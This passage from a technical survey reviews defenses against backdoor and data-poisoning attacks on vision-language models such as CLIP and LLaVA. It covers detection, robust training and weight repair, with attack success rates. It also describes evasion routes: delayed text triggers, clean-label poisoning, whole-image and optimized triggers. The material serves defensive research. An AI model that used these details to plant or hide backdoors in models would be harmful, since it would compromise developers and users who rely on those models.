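Chen and colleagues tested something close to this. In their hardest adaptive attack, they optimized the trigger so that marked images matched the target captions, and replaced the templates with varied natural descriptions of the target. AUROC fell to 0.9385, and the attack succeeded 11.03% of the time after filtering, compared with 78.69% without a defense and near-zero rates in the main experiment. They suggest that CASCADE holds up because the attacker optimizes against CLIP's embeddings and not against the captioning model. An attacker who optimized against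 both might do better.

In another test, benign pairs were deliberately mixed into a reference set of 50, and AUROC stayed above 0.87 even when they made up 80% of the set. CASCADE's ranking of pairs is evidently robust. But AUROC does not depend on ε, so neither experiment tests the guarantee. Testing it would require fixing ε and counting how many poisoned pairs pass.

The guarantee would also be weak even if its premise held perfectly. At ε = 0.05, it allows up to 5% of the poisoned pairs that reach the caption test to pass. If all 16,500 reached it, up to 825 would pass on average, more than enough for a backdoor in the Carlini and Terzis experiment. The guarantee does not cover pairs that enter the benign set at the mixture split, because they are never tested. All the decisions also share one reference set, so an unlucky choice of that set affects every decision. CASCADE's measured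 detection rates are therefore stronger evidence for it than its theorem is.

### Attention after fine-tuning on the suspect data

Screening is a different problem for generative VLMs. The usual setting is a company that fine-tunes models on data its customers upload. The training examples contain questions and answers as well as images, and the attacker's answer may be a plausible sentence. Several methods therefore fine-tune the model on the suspect data first, then examine how it processes each example.

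BYE ("Believe Your Eyes") examines attention, the set of weights that determines how much each part of the input contributes to the next word. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning*, noticed that a backdoored model concentrates its attention on the trigger and neglects the rest of the picture. They call this attention collapse and measure it by entropy. If a_t is the share of attention on image region t, the entropy is

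$$H = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t \log a_t$$

LLaVA-1.5 divides an image into T = 576 regions. Attention spread evenly over all of them has an entropy of log 576, about 6.4. If it is spread evenly over only four regions covering a small patch, the entropy is log 4, about 1.4.

BYE records the attention at the moment the model begins its answer and computes its entropy in every layer. Not every layer reacts to the trigger, so BYE fits a mixture of two bell curves to each layer's entropies and keeps the layer only if the distance between the two means is at least twice the combined spread, √(σ₁² + σ₂²). It then averages the entropy over the selected layers, fits another two-part mixture, and removes the examples in the low-entropy group. The separation rule also matters for a clean dataset, because fitting a two-part mixture always produces two groups.

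Rong and colleagues poisoned 10% of the examples in four datasets with a small black square and a fixed reply, such as "Backdoor Attack!". BYE detected the poisoned examples with an F1 score ranging from 87% to nearly 100%. After a second round of fine-tuning on the data BYE kept, the attack succeeded at most 1.40% of the time on LLaVA and between 6.87% and 12.40% on InternVL2.5.

The trigger's success rate after screening does not track the number of poisoned examples missed. In a set of satellite images, BYE missed about two of the 1,000 poisoned examples when screening for InternVL2.5, and the trigger still worked 7.18% of the time. In a captioning set, it missed almost 200 when screening for LLaVA, and the trigger worked 1.40% of the time. Detection scores therefore cannot fully replace retraining the model and testing it.

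Entropy screening depends on the trigger being small. *TCAP* (2026) explains that attention focused on a trigger covering few regions must have low entropy, but attention to a trigger spread over the whole image need not. Attention can follow a blended pattern across all 576 regions and be as dispersed as it is for a clean picture. *TCAP* instead measures how each attention head (one of the parallel attention units in a layer) divides its attention among the system instructions, the image and the user's text. In the deeper layers, triggered examples disturb this division in some heads even when entropy over the image stays normal.

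### Following the start of an answer

BYE takes its evidence from a single moment. EVO-Detect, the method in *Beyond Static Cues* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), instead follows the model through the first five words or word-pieces of its answer and collects two series of measurements, called flows.

The attention flow records the share of attention that goes to the image, the entropy, and how much the attention pattern changes from one step to the next. For the logits flow (logits are the raw scores behind a model's word probabilities), EVO-Detect computes the probabilities of the next word with the full input, with the text alone, and with the image alone. It then measures how much the probabilities for each partial input differ from those for the full input. If a phrase in the question is the trigger, removing the image should change the answer very little, while removing the text should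 change it greatly. A trigger in the image should produce the opposite pattern.

Unusual but clean examples can also produce odd measurements, so EVO-Detect compares each example's two series with the medians from 64 trusted clean examples. It also measures a set of control examples, such as images with harmless noise, and counts a deviation only if it is larger than the deviations of 90% of the controls. The final score weights the two series equally.

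EVO-Detect was tested on two models and four datasets, with triggers in the image, the text or both. After filtering and retraining, the average attack success rate was 3.3%, compared with 44.4% for TCAP and 76.2% for BYE. The hardest case was a dual trigger, which works only when its image and text parts appear together. Its average success rate was 5.2% with EVO-Detect, 71.8% with TCAP and 81.3% with BYE.

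The ranking is plausible because BYE's design offers little protection against text triggers, but the margins are less certain. EVO-Detect uses clean and control examples that the other two methods do not. When Huang, Xie and colleagues removed the normalization that uses these examples, average F1 fell from 88.9% to 68.2%. They also report much worse results for BYE than its original paper does. For InternVL2.5 on ScienceQA with a patch trigger, they report 83.5% attack success after BYE, while Rong and colleagues report 8.97% for the same model and dataset. The attack and fine-tuning details may differ, but the gap is wide enough to leave BYE's effectiveness uncertain even against the trigger it was designed to catch.

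An attacker who knows that the detector examines only five steps can delay the malicious text. With a dual trigger and a seven-token delay, the attack succeeded 43.3% of the time after filtering. Extending the window to twelve steps reduced this to 3.3% but required more computation. Even the standard version takes about four seconds per example, roughly twice as long as BYE or TCAP. At that rate, screening a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples takes about 11 hours, which is tolerable, but screening the 3.3 million pairs in CC3M would take about five months on the same hardware.

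### When the caption is correct

All these methods rely on poisoned examples being unusual in some measurable way. The similarity filter and CASCADE's mixture split check for captions that do not fit their images, while the density, attention and trajectory methods check for traces of the trigger in a model that has already learned it.

Clean-label poisoning avoids a mismatch between image and caption. An attacker who wants a trigger to mean "banana" adds it only to images that already have banana captions. Every caption is still true, so a human reviewer who overlooked the trigger would approve every pair. Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue in *HalluProbe* that this weakens any screening based on inconsistent labels. They suggest that defenses applied while the model is in use may work better against such attacks, but add that clean-label backdoors are generally weaker than those with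 altered captions.

As expected, the similarity filter was less effective against LC. In the CC3M comparison, its AUROC was above 0.99 for most attacks but 0.7864 for LC. CASCADE's mixture split was also insufficient, since a model trained on the pairs it kept had an attack success rate of 36.72%. The caption test reduced this to 0.84%, presumably because the poisoned captions still share a subject even when they are true.

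But clean captions about bananas share that subject too, so the caption test cannot separate them from the poisoned ones and may remove much of what the model would have learned about the target. Clean accuracy after CASCADE was 55.11% for LC, the lowest of the nine attacks. Losing the target class altogether would barely change a model's average accuracy over ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so accuracy on the target class is worth reporting separately.

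Methods that look for the trigger's own effect have a better chance of finding poisoned examples. Huang and colleagues tested one such method, DAO, against a clean-label attack with a poisoning rate of 0.07%. With a ResNet-50, the attack succeeded 95% of the time, and DAO detected the poisoned pairs with an AUROC of 0.97. With the vision transformer, the AUROC was only 0.71, but the attack succeeded just 19% of the time, so the model had barely learned the trigger and there was little for DAO to detect.

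The evidence is thinner for generative VLMs. Rong and colleagues gave all their poisoned examples the same false reply, so their results do not show whether BYE can detect poisoned examples with true answers. A conspicuous patch might still attract attention in such examples. Guo and colleagues cite an attack, CBV, that uses an image generator to make natural-looking poisoned pictures and leaves the labels unchanged. Those examples would have neither a mismatch between picture and label nor a visible patch.

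### What each method requires

Every method in this section requires access to the suspect training set, and the defender must train or fine-tune the final model on the examples left after screening, so someone who has only a downloaded checkpoint can't use any of them. The methods differ in their other requirements.

| Method | Internal access | Trusted material | Training before screening |
|---|---|---|---|
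| Similarity filter | Image and caption embeddings | An encoder without the backdoor | None with a ready-made encoder |
| Neighborhood density (SLOF, DAO) | Image embeddings | None | A full training run on the suspect data |
| CASCADE | Image and caption embeddings | A pretrained CLIP and a captioning model | None |
| BYE | Attention in every layer | None | Fine-tuning on the suspect data |
| TCAP | Attention of individual heads | None | Fine-tuning on the suspect data |
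| EVO-Detect | Attention in the last layer, next-word probabilities | 64 clean examples and a control set | Fine-tuning on the suspect data |

A method that needs no clean examples may still depend on clean models. CASCADE uses models trained by third parties to judge whether a caption is normal, and its captioning model would need retraining for a multilingual dataset. EVO-Detect explicitly requires 64 clean examples. Its performance held up fairly well when up to 5% of them were contaminated but deteriorated substantially at 10%.

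The training column can understate how much training a defense requires. Guo and colleagues list BYE and TCAP as needing no extra training, which is fair in that a fine-tuning company would train on the customer's data anyway. But if the screening flags any examples, the company must discard that model and fine-tune again. For a small adaptation, this takes a few more hours on a handful of GPUs, whereas a developer who screens pretraining data by neighborhood density must run pretraining a second time.

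## Robust training: learning from poisoned data without learning the backdoor

Poisoned examples cause harm only once training connects the trigger with the target. In a dual encoder, the contrastive loss makes this connection by repeatedly pulling the embedding of a deer image with the trigger toward the embedding of its cat caption. Robust training changes the procedure to weaken this pull, make it rarer or remove it, so the poisoned pairs can stay in the dataset.

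With robust training, the defender doesn't have to remove poisoned pairs outright, which is hard to do while the model is still learning. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023) tested removal in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, using one million pairs from CC3M with targeted poisoning. They knew which pairs were poisoned and used this to choose a similarity threshold after the first epoch. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, a threshold strict enough to remove 75% of the poisoned pairs would also have removed 98.3% of the clean ones.

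### RoCLIP: a new caption for each image

RoCLIP keeps a pool of caption embeddings, equal to 2% of the dataset in the main experiment. For each image in a batch, it finds the closest caption in the pool and trains on that pair instead of the original one. A photograph of a dog will usually get another caption about dogs. A deer image with a trigger and a false caption about cats will get a caption about deer or something unrelated, because early in training its embedding is still far from the captions about cats. After each batch, its captions replace the oldest ones in the pool.

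The loss keeps its usual form. If n(i) is the pool caption closest to image i, the image half becomes

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(s_{i,n(i)}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(s_{i,n(j)}/\tau)}$$

and the caption half changes in the same way. Many images find no good match in a random pool, so RoCLIP uses this loss only in every third epoch and the ordinary loss in between. It also augments the data throughout, by cropping, flipping and recoloring images and by deleting, swapping or replacing words in captions.

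Yang and colleagues trained CLIP from scratch on a million image-text pairs, with a patch in the corner of 150 images (0.015%). RoCLIP reduced the backdoor attack's success rate from 78% to zero and that of targeted poisoning from 93.75% to 12.5%. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet dropped from 9.6% to 6.63%, but the accuracy of a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the image embeddings) rose from 22.2% to 24.09%.

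The pool may contribute less to the defense than the method's name suggests. In a smaller test on 100,000 pairs, the patch worked 42.3% of the time without a defense, 0.67% with the pool alone, 0.33% with augmentation alone, and never with both. Augmentation alone also gave the best linear-probe accuracy on CIFAR-10, a ten-class image test, at 72.9% compared with 67.1% for the full method. Random cropping often cuts off a patch in the corner, so augmentation could defeat this trigger easily. The pool made a clearer difference against targeted poisoning, which succeeded 12.5% of the time with augmentation alone; the pool reduced that to zero.

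Heavier poisoning requires more frequent matching. When RoCLIP used the new loss every second epoch, targeted poisoning succeeded 12.5% of the time even at a 1% poisoning rate, but zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 21.3%, compared with 34.9% for ordinary CLIP.

### SafeCLIP: separate lessons for images and captions

In *Better Safe than Sorry*, Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023) tried to avoid this loss of accuracy. Their second method, SafeCLIP, compares images with captions only after the encoders have learned something about each separately.

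Training begins with five warm-up epochs in which the image encoder learns only from images and the text encoder only from captions. For an item with embedding z_i, the program finds the nearest neighbor NN(z_i) in a pool of the same kind and pulls an augmented copy of the item, z_i⁺, toward it:

$$\ell_i^{\text{single}} = -\log \frac{\exp(\langle \mathrm{NN}(z_i), z_i^{+}\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} \exp(\langle \mathrm{NN}(z_i), z_k^{+}\rangle/\tau)}$$

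The model learns to place images of deer near other images of deer, and captions about cats near other captions about cats. It cannot learn the false pairing at this stage because no term in the loss compares an image with a caption. The neighbors also help keep images that share a trigger from forming their own tight cluster.

SafeCLIP then runs one epoch of ordinary contrastive training at a hundredth of the normal learning rate, just enough to bring matching groups of images and captions together. It fits a mixture of two bell curves to the similarities of all pairs. Pairs with a probability above 0.9 of belonging to the high-similarity curve form the safe set, and the others form the risky set. The main training uses a different loss for each:

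$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}(\text{safe}) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{single}}(\text{risky})$$

After every epoch, SafeCLIP ranks the pairs again and enlarges the safe set by 1% of the dataset. A poisoned pair that enters the safe set can therefore drop out later. Huang and colleagues describe the method as part detection and part robust training. It belongs with robust training because the defender ends up with a trained model and the risky pairs still contribute to it.

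On the full CC3M set, the defended model had an attack success rate of 0% for BadNets, a label-consistent attack and WaNet, which slightly warps the image. The rate for a blended trigger was 0.3%. Without a defense, the rates ranged from 58.3% to 100%. The poisoning rate was 0.05% for BadNets and 0.15% for the others. The defended model's zero-shot ImageNet accuracy was 18.2%, compared with 19.4% for ordinary CLIP and 5.8% for RoCLIP. The comparison is somewhat unfair to RoCLIP, which trained for 24 epochs while the others trained for 48, although Yang and colleagues chose the shorter run because longer training makes RoCLIP easier to poison.

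The warm-up is sensitive to the number of slow contrastive epochs. With none, 12.28% of the poisoned pairs ended up in the safe set. One epoch reduced this to 0.09%, but a second raised it to 6.8%.

Another experiment tested an attacker who adds the trigger to images of the target class and leaves their captions true. After the warm-up, 94.5% of these images were in the risky set, and the attack failed completely against a linear probe. But the risky set initially holds about 89% of all pairs in the million-pair dataset, so a random split would have placed nearly as many of the triggered images there. The protection against this attack must therefore come mostly from augmentation and the neighbor pool.

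### Semantic Shield: outside knowledge about the picture

RoCLIP and SafeCLIP both treat an image as a single vector, while *Semantic Shield* (Ishmam and Thomas, 2024) works with small regions of the image. Before training, it prompts a language model, Vicuna, to list visual features that the caption implies, such as paws, fur and sharp nails for a dog. It generates 25 of these "knowledge elements" for each caption or object category and keeps the five that best match the image.

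The model first learns to align image regions with the elements. A trigger lands on a paw in one picture and on grass in another, so it has no consistent partner among them. A second loss term penalizes the image encoder when its attention to a region is out of proportion to that region's alignment. Finally, each pair receives a weight λ_i, equal to its best alignment score, which gives

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\mu_1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i\,\ell_i + \mu_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attention}}$$

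where ℓ_i is the ordinary contrastive loss for pair i, and μ₁ and μ₂ set the balance. If the caption of a marked deer mentions a cat, the elements describe a cat, few regions match them, and the pair counts for little. With a true caption the weight would stay high, and only the attention term would work against the trigger.

The experiments used COCO and Flickr30k, two collections of photographs with human-written captions, at a poisoning rate of 0.01%. On COCO without the defense, a triggered image retrieved a caption about the target as its top result 90.66% of the time for a patch and 100% of the time for two nearly invisible triggers. Semantic Shield cut these rates to 0.9% and zero. The attention term was essential, because with region alignment alone, a target caption still appeared among the top ten results for 88.38% of images with the WaNet trigger. In the patch test, the share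 of clean images that retrieved a correct caption in the top ten fell slightly, from 81.58% to 79.46%.

These attacks are surprisingly strong given how few poisoned examples they use. A rate of 0.01% is about three of Flickr30k's roughly 30,000 images, or 15 pairs if each image's five captions are counted separately. That is far fewer than the 300 examples in the Carlini and Terzis experiment. Starting from a pretrained image encoder may explain some of the difference, but the result needs replication. Ishmam and Thomas also expect the method to do worse on charts and abstract text, which have few recognizable features.

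### The same methods under heavier attack

Later tests have not matched all the near-zero attack success rates in the original papers. In *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) poisoned 0.5% of a million CC3M pairs, at least three times the poisoning rates in the SafeCLIP paper's main tests. Their own method, OTCCLIP, is a successor to RoCLIP.

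| Attack success rate at 0.5% poisoning | BadNets | Label-consistent | Blended | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 93.25% | 71.0% | 99.30% | 97.42% |
| RoCLIP | 11.72% | 5.31% | 23.71% | 26.27% |
| SafeCLIP | 0% | 0% | 5.47% | 3.43% |
| OTCCLIP | 0% | 0% | 0.3% | 0% |

OTCCLIP also gives every image a new caption from a pool, but chooses it by comparing image regions with individual words. It treats the comparison as a transport problem in which weight moves from regions to words, and the distance between a region and a word is one minus their similarity. It picks the caption with the smallest total distance, weighted by the amount moved. When Zhang and colleagues replaced this matching with RoCLIP's whole-image version, the success rate of targeted poisoning rose from zero to 12.5%.

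Zhang and colleagues also report the best clean accuracy for OTCCLIP, with an average of 13.1% over ten zero-shot tests, against 11.7% for SafeCLIP and 9.3% for RoCLIP. But the SafeCLIP and RoCLIP scores are identical to those in the original papers, which used much lower poisoning rates, so the accuracy figures and the attack figures probably describe different models. The RoCLIP paper reports an attack success rate of zero at 0.5% targeted poisoning, while Zhang and colleagues report 56.25% for RoCLIP at the same rate. They trained OTCCLIP for 32 epochs, and if they did the same for RoCLIP, the longer run could explain part of the gap.

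Triggers in text are a bigger problem. *ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) paired images of boats with captions about other subjects that ended in "Please return high-quality results." The captions were chosen for background details that suited the images, which makes the pairs look less mismatched. Adding the sentence to a search retrieved a boat as the first result 98.68% of the time in an undefended model, 91.15% with RoCLIP and 60.96% with SafeCLIP. RoCLIP did better against the one-word trigger "zx", where the rate was 48.21%. This may be because RoCLIP randomly deletes words, and deleting one word removes all of the short trigger but only a fraction of the long one.

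In their 2026 comparison, Liang and colleagues tested SafeCLIP on 500,000 pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned. It cut attack success to 0.37%, but clean accuracy fell to about 15–20%, from almost 60% for the original model. That is close to the 18.2% SafeCLIP reached when training from scratch on CC3M, so the low accuracy may be due more to the small training set than to the defense. Either way, a developer who already has a good pretrained model would lose most of its accuracy. None of these three comparisons includes Semantic Shield, so the only evidence for it comes from its inventors.

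### Instruction tuning on poisoned examples

Generative VLMs need a different approach because instruction tuning has no contrastive loss to modify. The model learns to write a particular answer to an image and question, and a backdoor forms when the trigger predicts that answer better than the content does. *Robust Anti-Backdoor Instruction Tuning in LVLMs* (Xun, Liang et al., 2025) presents RobustIT, a method that makes the trigger a less reliable predictor. It is for models in which only the word embeddings and the adapter, which connects the image encoder to the language model, are trained and everything else stays frozen.

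RobustIT adds a consistency term to the usual loss on the answers. It passes each image x through the adapter H twice, once unchanged and once after a flip or a slight change of color, A(x). It treats the question t similarly, with embeddings E and a copy B(t) in which some words are missing or replaced by synonyms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + \alpha\left(\lVert H(x)-H(A(x))\rVert^2 + \lVert E(t)-E(B(t))\rVert^2\right)$$

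A flipped picture of a dog still shows a dog, but many triggers depend on an exact position, color or word order. However, the loss only requires the two versions to have similar features. A model could do this by ignoring the trigger or by learning to recognize it in both versions. A symmetrical patch in the middle of the picture might also survive a flip.

The other component limits the adapter's activations. Xun and colleagues observed that training on poisoned data produces unusually sharp activations in some channels. RobustIT keeps a running average of each channel's activation, masks the more active half of the channels, and trains with the rest.

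The defense was tested by tuning Otter, a VLM with a one-billion-parameter language model, on data with 1% poisoned examples and seven kinds of trigger. On captions for Flickr30k, a blended trigger's success rate fell from 90.6% to 0.8%. The rate fell from 99.0% to 0.1% for TrojVQA, which uses an image and a text trigger together, and from 97.2% to 3.4% for VLTrojan, an attack designed for this type of model. Two of the other attacks were weak even without the defense, with success rates of 13.9% and 26.7%. Caption scores held steady or improved. On unpoisoned data, CIDEr rose from 36.1 to 54.1, though it is sensitive to style. SPICE, which compares the objects and relations in a caption, rose from 17.0 to 19.4.

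In a test with VLTrojan on COCO, the consistency term alone cut attack success from 81.92% to 3.28%, the channel mask alone cut it to 7.96%, and both together cut it to 0.58%. The explanation for why the mask works is doubtful, however, because the 7.96% comes from a setting with zero momentum, where the running average never updates under the method's own formula. The mask can't respond to the trigger in that setting, yet it did almost as well as the best setting with momentum above zero, which reached 6.98%. Masking half the channels may therefore help regardless of which half is masked.

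*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) presents MB-Defense, a method for text-only language models that deliberately adds a defensive trigger to the training data. Training merges this trigger and the attacker's into one internal representation, which further training then breaks. A VLM developer would have to adapt the method and test it on triggers in images before relying on it.

### Who can use these methods, and at what scale

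As with data screening, only the organization that trains the model can use robust training, so it protects no one if that organization is the attacker.

Robust training can benefit even people who can't do it themselves. Many models share a few encoders, so a developer who trains an encoder robustly protects everyone who builds on it. Those users still have to trust the developer's claim or test the encoder themselves.

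Scale is a more serious problem for the dual-encoder methods. The largest dataset in any of these experiments is CC3M, less than a hundredth the size of CLIP's 400 million pairs. Yang and colleagues compared three dataset sizes at a 0.05% poisoning rate. After the warm-up, the poisoned share of the safe set was 0.00176% with 100,000 pairs, 0.000375% with a million and 0.000606% with three million. These shares amount to about 0.1, 0.4 and 3 poisoned pairs. They conclude that SafeCLIP can protect large datasets. Three poisoned pairs are harmless, but between one million and three million pairs, the number of poisoned pairs grew faster than the dataset.

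This comparison assumes that the number of poisoned examples grows with the dataset. If an attacker can plant only 300 examples, those examples would make up a far smaller share of 400 million pairs, and SafeCLIP might let none of them through, though nobody has tested this.

Some settings would need to change for larger datasets. SafeCLIP adds 1% of the data to the safe set per epoch, so a run that passes over a huge dataset only a few times would leave most pairs in the risky set, where the model never learns which caption goes with which image. Its slow contrastive epoch would take about 12,200 updates with 400 million pairs and CLIP's batch size, compared with about 2,000 in the million-pair experiment. Just doubling the length of that epoch let in many more poisoned pairs. Semantic Shield would have to generate 10 billion knowledge elements for the same 400 million pairs if it used 25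 per caption. The small experiments may also understate the loss of accuracy. A defense that lowers ImageNet accuracy by one point in a model that scores 19% could lower it by more in one that scores 76%.

Testing on large datasets matters much less for instruction tuning, because real fine-tuning sets are often small. LLaVA's had 158,000 examples. The RobustIT experiments drew on a dataset of 2.8 million examples but probably used only a small part of it, since the reported time for ordinary tuning, about 20 minutes, is far too short for three passes over the full set. It is still unclear whether the results hold for larger models, and many VLMs have language models with far more than one billion parameters.

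### What each method requires

All five methods need the suspect training set and control of the training code. None needs examples known to be clean, but Yang and colleagues suggest that a small clean set would help SafeCLIP at poisoning rates around 0.5%. At those rates, its warm-up failed to separate most of the poisoned pairs.

| Method | What the defender must be able to change | Trusted material | Added cost |
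|---|---|---|---|
| RoCLIP | Both encoders, from the start of training | None | About 6% more time per epoch |
| SafeCLIP | Both encoders, from the start of training | None | About 30% more training time |
| OTCCLIP | Both encoders, from the start of training | None | Repeated transport calculations for each image |
| Semantic Shield | Both encoders, including the image encoder's attention | A language model and a pretrained image encoder | Generating knowledge elements before training |
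| RobustIT | The adapter and word embeddings | A frozen image encoder and language model | About 14% more training time |

The trusted components are a real weakness for RobustIT, which cannot remove a backdoor that came with a downloaded image encoder.

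## Model fine-tuning: removing a backdoor from trained weights

A defender who has only a finished checkpoint can try to repair it, but can't use data screening or robust training. Continuing to train the model on clean examples is the obvious way to remove the backdoor, but it often fails because clean examples contain no trigger, so the loss stays low whether or not the model still links the trigger to the target.

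In *CleanCLIP*, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning on clean data with the ordinary contrastive loss barely weakened a backdoor. They trained CLIP from scratch on CC3M with 1,500 poisoned pairs, then fine-tuned it on 100,000 clean pairs. The success rate of a BadNets patch fell from 99.94% to 99.8%.

### CleanCLIP: adding a loss within each modality

CleanCLIP keeps the contrastive loss and adds a self-supervised one. Like SafeCLIP's warm-up loss, the added loss compares images only with images and captions only with captions, but it pulls each item's augmented copy toward the item itself instead of toward a neighbor. The full objective is a weighted sum,

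$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{self}}$$

and both weights are 1 by default. The new term trains the image encoder to group pictures by what they look like, which works against the tight cluster that triggered images form in a backdoored model. The contrastive term keeps images aligned with their captions. With the self-supervised term alone, attack success fell below 1%, but zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet dropped from about 19% to between 11% and 13%.

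With both terms, the success rate fell to 10.46% for BadNets, 9.8% for a blended trigger, 0.1% for WaNet and 11.08% for a label-consistent attack. Accuracy stayed within one point of the original. Bansal and colleagues also poisoned the full-size public CLIP and repaired it with 250,000 clean pairs, which reduced attack success from 94.6% to 17% and accuracy from 58.4% to 57%.

The repair needs a lot of clean data, at least for patches. The BadNets patch still worked 53% of the time with 10,000 clean pairs and 50.32% of the time with 50,000, while the blended trigger worked only 5.9% of the time with 10,000. The source of the data also matters. When the clean pairs came from COCO instead of CC3M, accuracy fell to about 15%, and the patch worked 29.31% of the time.

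A developer who only needs a classifier for a fixed set of classes can use a simpler method, fine-tuning the image encoder on labeled images. When Bansal and colleagues did this with 50,000 ImageNet images, no attack succeeded more than 0.17% of the time. But the developer needs enough labeled images to teach the classifier its task. With 5,000 images, the BadNets patch also stopped working, but the classifier's accuracy was only about 12%.

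### Three ways past CleanCLIP

The self-supervised loss seems to help most when the model was not pretrained with it. Verma, Bhatt and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective*, pretrained models on poisoned sets of 3 million and 6 million pairs. They trained some models with only the contrastive loss and others with a self-supervised loss as well. The models trained with both losses had better zero-shot accuracy, but CleanCLIP could not remove their backdoors without significantly reducing it, even after extensive tuning.

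A plausible explanation is that these models learned the backdoor while already satisfying the self-supervised loss, so further training on that loss does little to remove it. An experiment in the original paper supports this explanation. When Bansal and colleagues used both losses during pretraining on poisoned data, three of the four attacks still succeeded more than 88% of the time.

A user repairing a downloaded model may not know which objective it was trained with, and several successors to CLIP use self-supervised losses because they improve accuracy. The user also can't measure the attack success rate without knowing the trigger, so it is unclear when to stop fine-tuning.

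CleanCLIP also depends on its augmentations. *Perturb and Recover* (Singh, 2026) shows that simple structured triggers, used in ordinary BadNets and blended attacks, can bypass both CleanCLIP and RoCLIP. The proposed reason is that strong augmentations change images in ways that are unrelated to these patterns. If so, both methods rely on an implicit assumption about the trigger, which a defender does not know in practice.

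The third problem is triggers that the attacker has optimized. Kong, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Antidote*, tested CleanCLIP on a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder and a BadCLIP backdoor. CleanCLIP reduced attack success only from 98.81% to 94.44%.

*GARD* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports a different figure, 19.97%, for CleanCLIP against the same attack with the same kind of encoder. CleanCLIP had 500,000 clean pairs in that test, and the attack targeted mushrooms instead of bananas. With a vision transformer (ViT-B/32), BadCLIP still succeeded 77.48% of the time after CleanCLIP training on the 500,000 pairs, and 99.92% of the time after training on 20,000 ImageNet images. The difference in clean data could therefore explain much of the disagreement. The backdoor stayed largely usable in all of these tests except the one at 19.97%.

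Singh's own method, Perturb and Recover (PAR), is a fine-tuning repair that avoids strong augmentation and so makes one fewer assumption about the trigger. When Wang and colleagues tested it with 500,000 clean pairs, its results depended heavily on the encoder. With a ResNet-50, PAR reduced the success rates of all six attacks to 2.5% or less, but clean accuracy was only about 49% to 50%, compared with 57% to 59% for five of the six undefended models. With ViT-B/32, BadNets still succeeded 41.16% of the time and BadCLIP 19.59%.

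### InverTune: guessing the target, then the trigger

Defenders could repair a model more directly if they had something that behaved like the trigger. Adversarial perturbations, which are input changes optimized to mislead a model, can serve this purpose. On a backdoored model, they tend to push images toward the attacker's target because training has already created a shortcut to it.

Sun, Li and colleagues, in *InverTune*, presented in February 2026, use this tendency in three steps:

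1. They compute a universal adversarial perturbation, one pattern that misleads the model on many different images. The class whose text gains most in similarity is the suspected target.
2. They search for a mask and a pattern that move images toward that target. Other terms in the loss keep the trigger small, preserve the look of the picture and limit how far its embedding drifts. This is trigger inversion, which some model detectors also use.
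3. They compare the model's activations on clean images and on images with the reconstructed trigger. They cluster the neurons that react most strongly and fine-tune only those, while holding the overall pattern of image-text similarities close to the original.

In its own tests, InverTune reduced BadCLIP's success rate from 98.36% to 0.49%, with a tenth of the clean data earlier methods used. Clean accuracy on ImageNet averaged 54.96% across six attacks.

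InverTune's later steps depend on the first step identifying the correct target. Wang and colleagues tested this by building a BadCLIP variant whose target was "banana" and whose trigger covered the whole image. InverTune, which uses a local patch to find the target, wrongly identified it as "screen", and the repair lowered attack success only from 93.77% to 72.62%. When they supplied the correct target and changed nothing else, attack success fell to 3.45%. This suggests that the inversion and tuning steps work reasonably well on this trigger and that the main weakness is in identifying the target.

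### Class-wise prompt tuning: moving the captions instead

Class-wise Backdoor Prompt Tuning (CBPT), by Kong and colleagues, leaves both encoders as they are and changes the text that describes each class. It relies on the observation that BadCLIP's triggered images lie close enough to the target caption in embedding space to be misclassified, but still form a cluster apart from real images of the target. A better-placed text embedding could therefore match the real images without matching the triggered ones.

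CBPT learns four prompt vectors for each class and alternates between two optimizations. In the inner one, it takes a clean image v and picks the wrong class that currently matches it best as the supposed target. It then looks for a small perturbation δ that moves the image's embedding away from the original and toward a real picture of that class, v_pos:

$$\min_{\delta}\; s(v+\delta,\, v) - s(v+\delta,\, v_{\text{pos}})$$

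Here s is the cosine similarity between two image embeddings. In the outer optimization, CBPT adjusts the prompts so that the perturbed image no longer matches the supposed target and gets nearly the same class probabilities as the clean one. An ordinary classification loss protects accuracy.

For v_pos, CBPT uses the picture of the supposed target that lies farthest away. Against BadCLIP, this reduced attack success to 0.54%, compared with 7.61% for a random picture and 24.71% for the closest one. Evidently, the repair is less effective when the trigger is imitated less closely.

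Kong and colleagues used 16,000 labeled ImageNet images, 16 per class. Averaged over seven attacks, attack success fell from 85.17% to 0.39%, while clean accuracy went from 58.87% to 58.86%. These are the best combined figures of any dual-encoder repair discussed here, but they apply only when the model classifies images into the classes the prompts cover.

### GARD: repairing without a target

GARD, published in November 2026, also uses adversarial perturbations but doesn't try to identify a target. It searches for perturbations that move an image's embedding as far as possible from its original position, then trains the encoder so that they move the embedding less.

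The design follows from a small experiment with two backdoored encoders. BadCLIP's trigger is a 16 × 16 patch, while BadVision, Liu and Zhang's attack on image encoders, spreads a faint optimized pattern over the whole picture. Wang and colleagues perturbed 256 clean images, either slightly everywhere or only inside a 32 × 32 patch at the center, and measured how much the probability of the attacker's target rose. On the BadVision encoder, the global change raised it by 30.61 percentage points and the patch by 0.03. On the BadCLIP encoder, the global change raised it by 0.11 points and the patch by 3.43, even though the patch differed from the real trigger in size and position.

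GARD therefore creates both versions of each clean image, a globally perturbed x^g and a patched x^p. With f(x) for the image embedding, it minimizes

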